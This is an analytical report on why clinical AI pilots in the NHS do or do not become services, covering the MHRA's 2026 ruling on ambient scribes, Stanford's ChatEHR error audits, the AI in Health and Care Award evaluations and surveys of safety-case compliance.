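On 29 July 2026 the device regulator set out which ambient voice tools count as medical devices. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine worked examples, which separate tools that record a clinician's decisions from tools that help make them. A tool is not a device if it transcribes, summarises, drafts a discharge letter from the record, or suggests codes for conditions named aloud, as long as a clinician reviews the result. It becomes a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments,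 or orders tests by itself. An outside body must certify devices in Class IIa or above. TORTUS reached Class IIa in June, the first scribe to do so under the British scheme. Stanciuc's report that no scribe in use is regulated as a medical device is therefore too sweeping, though the regulator does not treat scribes in general as devices.

The ruling incidentally supports University College London's argument that MiADE was not a device. One of the regulator's examples is a tool that turns a summary into structured problem-list entries for the clinician to accept or reject, which is very nearly what MiADE did.

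Another pair of examples shows the weakness of the approach. Two products do the same job of summarising a conversation, but only one is a device, because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The law defines devices by their intended purpose, so the regulator had little choice, but a summary that leaves out the word "null" does the same harm however the product is advertised. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* raises this objection and adds that individual clinicians and trusts will now bear more of the responsibility when a note is wrong. *Ambient voice technology regulation*, from the industry's trade body techUK, replies that a scribe doesn't need the same rules as software that reads scans, and that trusts can still demand device status when they buy.

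Both are right, and the second point matters more than techUK may have intended. A trust that insists on Class IIa gets an outside check on the product, which the register doesn't provide, but has fewer suppliers to choose from.

In its letter, NHS England presented the ruling as reflecting the advice of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published its recommendations six weeks later. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) set out on 6 October how the government would act on them.

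### A hospital that built its own

Stanford Medicine in California built its own software, and its account is more open about errors than anything a British hospital has published on this kind of tool. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospital began in January 2024 with a private website where staff could use language models on patient records inside the hospital's own secure cloud. Having to copy the text across by hand put staff off, so the hospital built ChatEHR, which sits in a tab of the record system.

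A doctor opens the tab and picks the kinds of data and the dates to include. The software collects that part of the record, splits it if it is too long for one model to process, chooses a model and returns an answer, usually within 20 seconds. Fetching the record takes most of the time. The hospital can swap one company's model for another's without changing the screen.

About 150 people tested the tool in the first half of 2025. In September the hospital opened it to all of its roughly 7,000 doctors and advanced practitioners, on condition that they watched a training video, which told them to verify the answers. By the time of the paper, 1,075 had watched the video, and there had been 23,000 sessions in about three months. Shah and colleagues call these people routine users, which is generous because about 100 use the tool on a given day. But 729 had come back to it over more than two weeks,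 a number MiADE never came close to.

The hospital keeps a log of every session, and this is how it knows what people use the tool for. Summaries are the commonest task, at 30% of requests. From a tenth of the sessions, the team took 719 summaries, split them into separate statements and compared each one with the record. It counted two kinds of error:

- **Hallucinations**, statements with nothing in the record behind them. There were 0.73 per summary.
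- **Inaccuracies**, statements that the record contradicts, such as a blood result of 5.0 when the record has 3.5. There were 1.60 per summary.

Half of the summaries had at most one such error. An earlier analysis of the pilot found that most errors concerned the order of events, numbers, or who had done what. The paper does not grade errors by severity, so it is unclear how much harm an average of 2.33 per summary could cause. That average had barely fallen from 2.49 in the pilot. User ratings would not have revealed the problem, because only about 5% of users gave feedback, two-thirds of it favourable, and a reader who has not checked the record cannot spot a wrong date.

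The hospital also runs seven fixed tasks, such as finding patients who might suit hospice care. These are easier to supervise because the right answers are known for a set of test patients, and staff repeat the test whenever a company changes or withdraws a model. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions they reviewed. Reaching this stage took work, as nurses in an early trial judged only one in eight of the draft shift summaries usable.

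Shah and colleagues put first-year savings at $6 million, but the financial figures are mostly estimates. The value of about $2.2 million for the chat tool assumes that 100 people a day each ask three questions and save ten minutes per question, and nobody measured the time saved. Shah and colleagues also write that a task sparing case managers 120 chart reviews a day saves about four hours, but in short periods that do not lead to more work being done. If that is true in California, the 80% in the London calculation looks optimistic.

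An NHS trust could copy Stanford's monitoring more easily than its software. Stanford's data scientists worked inside the IT department, and it already had rules for approving AI. Most trusts would buy a summariser, but they could still ask the supplier for the logs and count the errors in a sample each month.

### Why scribes overtook the extraction platforms

The simplest and probably most important reason scribes spread so quickly is that they help the person using them within minutes. A doctor can finish clinic with the letters already drafted, whereas a coded problem list mainly helps a colleague or a researcher later on. The June 2025 warning is good evidence for this explanation. Clinicians were using scribes before their employers had approved them, and NHS England had to tell them to stop, which has never been necessary with MedCAT.

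Ready-made connections to the record explain only part of the fast adoption of scribes. CogStack cannot be used until engineers have connected it to the hospital's databases, but a scribe needs only a microphone. In the London trial, doctors used TORTUS in a separate window alongside the record. Connections matter more for the next stage, and NHS England now tells trusts to buy only products that can link to their records, partly because staff can paste a note into the wrong patient's file. EHR companies that sell their own scribes will have an advantage there. Summarisers depend more on a connection, and Stanford's first attempt suffered from the lack of one.

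The national purchasing register opened seven months after the warning about widespread use, so it was a response to demand and not the cause of the early adoption. National purchasing may well explain adoption from now on, because a region can sign one contract for 15 trusts, while CogStack had to win over each hospital separately. Suppliers also have sales staff, which a university team does not.

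Data-access requirements were lighter for scribes. A scribe records one conversation for that patient's own care, so the trust can rely on the same expectations that let a doctor take notes. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that patients don't have to give explicit consent, though staff must be open about the recording. Scribes also don't require the trust to copy an archive, mask records or go through a research committee. This explains why they came into use faster than CRIS or Foresight, but not why they did better than MiADE, which the trust had also approved for direct care but few doctors used.

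Another difference, as important as any of these, is how much work clinicians must do before they can use the software. Extraction software needs each hospital's clinicians to label hundreds of documents. General language models already cover most of the vocabulary, and a doctor can adapt a scribe by pasting in a single old letter. This removes the labelling, which CogStack's teams found the hardest work to get clinicians to do, but the doctor has to check each draft instead.

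Patients may yet slow adoption. In a YouGov survey of 4,039 adults for Healthwatch England in April 2026, 89% did not know whether a scribe had been used at any of their NHS appointments in the past year, and only 28% would be comfortable with one in a conversation about mental health, according to Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent*. In the London trial, where staff asked for written consent, 92% of the patients they approached agreed. Patients seem willing to accept the tool when asked, which is an argument for asking even though the rules don't require it.

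## Evaluations across hospitals: what stops pilots from becoming services

Most of the cases so far concern one product at a few hospitals, so local circumstances could explain any of their results. MiADE, for instance, might have had more users if Epic had let its makers design the screen. Studies of many hospitals can show which obstacles recur, but only one of the large studies is about clinical text analysis. The others cover AI in general, mostly software that analyses scans, or digital tools of every kind, so their findings apply only in part to text platforms.

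### Ninety-four research projects, few of them in hospitals

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A survey on clinical natural language processing in the United Kingdom*, searched the databases of British and European research funders for projects that applied NLP to medicine and involved a UK organisation. By early 2022 there were 94, with a total budget of £41.97 million, up from two with a total of £0.37 million ten years earlier.

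Wu and colleagues mapped the field's funders, projects, people and organisations as a network and scored each organisation by its links, giving more weight to links with well-connected partners. The ten highest-scoring organisations were all universities. Projects funded by Innovate UK, the government agency that helps companies develop products, had only two links to the rest of the network. The researchers who built the methods therefore seldom worked with companies that might have sold and supported those methods.

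The projects had produced 431 publications, and Wu and colleagues reviewed the 107 that met their criteria:

| Text that the researchers analysed | Studies |
|---|---|
| Scientific literature | 58 |
| Patient records | 31 |
| Social media | 11 |
| Other | 7 |

Of the 31 studies of patient records, 21 used CRIS, the de-identified register at South London and Maudsley. Only six of the 107 studies (5.6%) were about software that ran in the NHS or built on a system that did.

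That percentage makes the field look worse than it was, because it counts programs that were never meant for a ward, such as one that finds protein names in journal articles. If all six studies used patient records, they make up about a fifth of the studies that did. The search also started from research grants, so it would have missed tools that trusts built with their own money. However, the standard for "deployed" is as low here as in CogStack's count of trusts.

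Wu and colleagues identify four obstacles: access to hospital notes, too little computing power in the secure environments that hold them, a shortage of labelled examples, and difficulty in sharing trained models. They know the field well, and several had worked on CRIS or CogStack, but the list is their judgement and they did not count how many projects each obstacle stopped. They give the most evidence for the access problem. Britain has no open collections of hospital notes like those available to American researchers. An earlier project had labelled a set of British notes and offered portions to other researchers, but the application process was complex and nobody used it.

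They also suggest that American hospitals use NLP more in ordinary care because the Affordable Care Act of 2010 gave them a reason to extract information from their notes, while British governments published white papers that encouraged AI in general. This is plausible, since the largest reported gains from CogStack are in coding for payment, but the two countries differ in many other ways.

Since then, hospitals have made some progress on sharing models. Wu and colleagues describe a pilot in which several NHS hospitals exchanged MedCAT models under a common agreement. One of the hospitals was Norfolk and Norwich, which may be the "East Anglia" site in CogStack's early announcements.

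Reviews of medical AI in general describe the same gap between building a tool and using it. Carroll and colleagues cite a systematic review of AI in intensive care that found a growing number of prototypes but little progress towards testing them with current patients.

### Thirteen evaluations and what delayed them

The government tried to close this gap with the AI in Health and Care Award, which allocated more than £100 million between 2020 and 2024. Projects could enter at any of four phases, from feasibility tests (Phase 1) to use at many sites with an independent evaluator (Phase 4). Thirteen products had Phase 4 evaluations, and eight analysed medical images, such as mammograms or photographs of skin. The only one that NHS England describes as using NLP was eHub, which sorted patients' requests for GP appointments. The award's lessons are therefore about AI tools in general. CogStack's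 coding project was in Phase 3, so it did not have a Phase 4 evaluation.

NHS England's account of those lessons draws on work by the company Unity Insights, which read the evaluation plans and interviewed the evaluators between October 2022 and March 2023. Only four of the thirteen evaluations had interim results by then, so the lessons are mostly about getting started. Unity Insights had also co-evaluated two of the products, so it was partly reviewing its own work.

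Much of the delay came from agreements about data. The supplier, the evaluator and each hospital had to settle who would hand over the data and who would remove patients' identities. Some hospitals wanted everyone to sign the same data-sharing agreement again every year. Other teams had trouble getting data because they had classed their work as service evaluation, which does not require the Health Research Authority's approval. Hospital research offices and the managers of national datasets refused to release data without proof of that approval. A letter from the authority confirming that the work was service evaluation helped to resolve this.

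The design of the award caused some delays too. Suppliers led the projects, and NHS England appointed the evaluators only after it had chosen the winners. By then the suppliers had planned where to install their products, and some of the hospitals lacked the staff or the motivation to take part. NHS England now advises allowing at least two years for an evaluation across several sites, including several months each for planning and approvals, recording how the service worked beforehand, and letting staff get used to the tool.

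The evaluators of a software tool for chest images planned to compare four hospitals that used it with four that did not. They recruited only two hospitals to use it, and these sent fewer images than expected because clinicians were not using the results to treat patients. The evaluators switched to old scans and planned to ask 60 clinicians what they would do if they disagreed with the software. Slow contracts might explain why they recruited two hospitals too few, but cannot explain why clinicians at the two that had the tool did not use its results in treatment.

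Carroll and colleagues report that, in the later evaluation of the whole programme, only three of the nine completed Phase 4 projects clearly showed a benefit to the NHS. Some of the other six had measured the wrong outcomes, ended too soon or lacked figures from before the tool was introduced. Those six tools remained unproven and may still work, but a finance director choosing what to buy may treat them the same as tools that do not.

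Some of the shortfall in benefit was probably real, though. *Lessons From the NHS AI Awards*, by Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, reports on several products that their centre at King's College London evaluated. Many were accurate when tested alone, but some created extra work that departments could not sustain. Other evaluators measured accuracy that differed from the company's reported figures.

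Only two of the thirteen evaluations were randomised trials. Most of the others compared hospitals before and after they started using the tool, and some also included similar hospitals that did not use it. NHS England defends this choice because suppliers keep updating their software and hospitals drop out, which are hard to accommodate in a rigid trial. An interim report on AI for stroke care shows the drawback of these more flexible designs. More patients were having thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from an artery, but the evaluators could not tell whether the software was responsible or the treatment was spreading nationally anyway.

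### What the NHS AI Lab returned

The award was the largest part of the NHS AI Lab, which the government launched in 2019. According to Digital Health News' *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (2025), NHS England commissioned the University of Edinburgh in March 2024 to find out whether the Lab had achieved its aims. Sources give different figures for the Lab's budget. Arden & GEM's *Independently evaluating the impact of the NHS AI Lab* reports that a spending review cut it from £250 million to £143.5 million, while *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab*, from the university's Usher Institute, gives £170 million.

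The Edinburgh team read 1,021 documents, interviewed 85 people and observed 12 meetings. Health economists from Arden & GEM, an NHS support organisation, estimated returns only for mature products whose benefits they could measure with confidence. Their best result was an estimated saving of more than £44 million across 150,000 patients, from a £1.25 million project whose tool helped clinicians make urgent treatment decisions.

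The saving works out at about £290 per patient. Public summaries do not name the tool, but the description fits the stroke software. If so, the estimate depends on how many of these patients would have had the treatment anyway, which the interim report left open. One success chosen from the most mature products is also weak evidence of the return on the Lab's whole budget. Computer Weekly's *Edinburgh University evaluation of NHS AI Lab finds early promise* quotes the Edinburgh team's warning that it is "hard to predict how valuable these new technologies will be".

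The team also found that many projects went to popular areas such as diagnostics, which is consistent with eight of the thirteen products being image readers. It found that national plans sometimes did not match hospitals' needs, such as help with planning their resources.

Mozaffar, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *A system-level analysis of challenges and strategies for scaling artificial intelligence*, used the same interviews and ten case studies to examine why so few pilots spread. They describe what happened to suppliers after the funding. One expected to wait about two years for the commercial agreement it needed to sell its product, and nobody had explained this at the start. Another thought it would be a shame to switch off its software when the project ended, so it let the pilot hospitals keep using it for free in return for feedback. The tool had no running budget and would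 last only as long as the supplier was willing to keep providing it. Hospitals that considered buying a tool also wanted to evaluate it again themselves, which frustrated suppliers who had just been through an evaluation elsewhere.

Mozaffar and colleagues sort 15 obstacles into four underlying problems:

- Funding pays for pilots, but no clear route leads from a pilot to a purchase.
- Regulators, buyers and policymakers each control one step, and nobody coordinates them.
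- Hospitals add AI to existing services without redesigning them.
- Suppliers have to spend money years before they can expect sales.

They argue that these problems reinforce one another, which seems right. For example, a supplier is less willing to invest when it cannot see how a hospital would buy the product. But interviews cannot show how many of the award's 86 projects each problem stopped, or which problem to fix first.

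The choice of interviewees also matters. The Lab's leaders supplied the first list of names, although the researchers then looked beyond it. *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England* (Cresswell and Williams, 2026) reports that 36 of the 85 interviewees worked for NHS England or the health department, or had worked for the Lab. Another 14 were suppliers. Clinicians have no separate category, though some may be among the 17 "others". People who ran or sold the products would naturally talk about procurement and funding, while a doctor who had tried one and given up might have had a different explanation.

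Cresswell and Williams compared the Lab with two earlier national programmes, drawing on 1,079 interviews over 15 years. One was the £12 billion attempt in the 2000s to give hospitals a common set of record systems. All three programmes lacked good baseline figures. Budgets ran from year to year, and decision-makers preferred launching new programmes to extending old ones. Each evaluation reached similar lessons, but the next programme rarely applied them. An encouraging exception was the middle programme's pairing of advanced hospitals with others that wanted to catch up. One clinical leader described doing in a year what had taken the partner hospital five.

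### How many tools have their safety documents

For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England in early 2025. They asked how many digital tools each organisation used and how many had safety cases under DCB0129, the standard for makers, and DCB0160, the standard for the organisations that use them. The survey covered all digital health tools, with or without AI. Of the 239 organisations, 204 replied and 178 gave usable numbers, covering 14,747 installations. A product used at ten trusts counts as ten installations, because each trust has to assess it separately.

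| Safety cases on record | Share of tools | Installations behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Both the maker's and the user's | 17.3% | 9,292 |
| The maker's only | 8.7% | 8,560 |
| The user's only | 4.6% | 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 8,536 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations did not answer every question. The median trust had both documents for 24.5% of its tools. The pooled figure is lower because trusts that reported many tools tended to have documents for a smaller share of them.

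These numbers depend on what each organisation counted. Some trusts reported three tools and one reported 1,115. One organisation included only its five core record systems, so its percentage is hard to compare with that of a trust that listed everything. A missing document also does not prove that the work wasn't done. One trust said that suppliers should provide their safety cases by default but that it kept no record of them. Two of the four researchers earn money from clinical safety services, so they could benefit from a worrying result, although the replies came from the trusts themselves.

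Oskrochi and colleagues treat a missing document as a failure to meet the minimum legal requirement. At the time of the survey, NHS bodies could still depart from the standards for a good reason, but failing to keep a record is hardly a good reason.

Many of the undocumented tools are old. The Clinical Safety Officer Council, a professional group, argued in 2024 that the risk is probably lower for systems that have run for years without trouble. Oskrochi and colleagues reply with cases in which faults stayed hidden. A fault in the breast screening system lasted nine years and affected 122,000 women, and an error in a heart-risk calculator lasted seven years. Their reply is convincing, because years without a reported fault are weak evidence of safety if nobody is looking for one.

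In an August 2026 follow-up, NHS trusts had an average of the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers, according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*. Clinicians usually did this work alongside other duties. The average trust in the first survey had 107 tools. At roughly 1,600 working hours a year for a full-time post, that leaves about 19 hours a year for each tool, including new safety cases, updates and incidents. Thirteen organisations still reported full compliance, and the largest of them had 50 tools.

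### When the money was already there

Trust leaders usually name money first. NHS Providers, which represents the trusts, received 185 replies from 134 trusts to a survey on digital transformation, and 73% named funding as a barrier, according to UKAuthority's *Survey shows barriers to transformation in NHS*. UKAuthority's *Survey shows most NHS trusts lack funding for digital transformation* reports that in another NHS Providers survey, with 160 responses, 81% disagreed that they had enough money to invest in digital change. Most public bodies would say the same, and neither survey shows that a running budget would have kept any particular tool in use.

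In 2023 NHS England began funding 12 networks, covering 66 trusts, to buy AI tools that read chest scans. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* studied the first stage from March to September 2024, using 51 interviews, 57 observations and 166 documents. The evaluators found that buying and installing the tools took longer than expected, even with the funding in place. Local approval procedures and IT systems varied between trusts, and staff with heavy workloads had little time to learn about the tools or help choose them.

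Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics*, published in March 2026, reports results from live use. The software prioritised about 90% of images with a high suspicion of cancer at the trusts where the evaluators could measure this. Radiology departments were more likely to report urgent images within 24 hours. Costs were lower than just before the tools arrived, but the gain in patients' health was negligible. The number of people called for follow-up rose at some trusts and fell at others, and the evaluators could not establish why.

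Many trusts lacked the data to monitor the tools' effects, and NHS England had apparently not considered this when it chose which sites to fund. One trust had a grant to buy software but had to stop using its tool when the supplier went bankrupt.

### The usual explanations, measured and unmeasured

The commonest explanations for failed pilots rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Explanation | What researchers have counted | What people told interviewers or pollsters |
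|---|---|---|
| Slow approvals | Missing safety documents, but not the length of delays | Award teams spent months on contracts, approvals and data agreements |
| Poor integration | Nothing across hospitals | In a trial of heart-scan software at 20 trusts, busy IT teams limited the number of updates, as Carroll and colleagues report |
| Lack of staff | Hours of clinical safety officers | Seconded staff without project experience delayed some chest-scan launches |
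| No running budget | Nothing after pilots ended | Most trust leaders name funding, and a supplier kept its tool running free |
| Weak proof of benefit | Three clear successes among nine completed evaluations | Hospitals want to repeat evaluations for themselves |
| Clinicians' time | Nothing across hospitals | Half of trust leaders say that daily pressures affect training and the use of technology |

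Researchers have therefore measured proof of benefit best, and have hardly measured the two explanations that project teams mention most, approvals and integration.

If trusts run thousands of tools without safety documents, as the safety survey indicates, the need for those documents does not generally keep software out of hospitals. It may still delay careful newcomers, such as a university team that has to write a safety case nobody ever required for a 20-year-old laboratory system.

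AI scribes spread quickly and overtook text-extraction tools, although both face the same safety standards, IT departments and overworked clinicians. These shared obstacles can explain why adoption is slow, but not why scribes spread faster. Evidence of benefit does not explain the difference either, because trusts bought scribes on evidence that was no stronger.

Time saved for clinicians might explain the difference, since scribes save typing, but nobody has measured it across hospitals. The chest-image software that doctors ignored gave them another result to consider, and some of the products that King's evaluated left departments with more work. Comparing the minutes each tool adds to and saves from its users' work would test this explanation without new technology. The award funded 86 projects, enough to compare. For each one, somebody could have recorded the dates of approval and first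 use, the number of weekly users, the time they spent on the tool and who paid after the grant.
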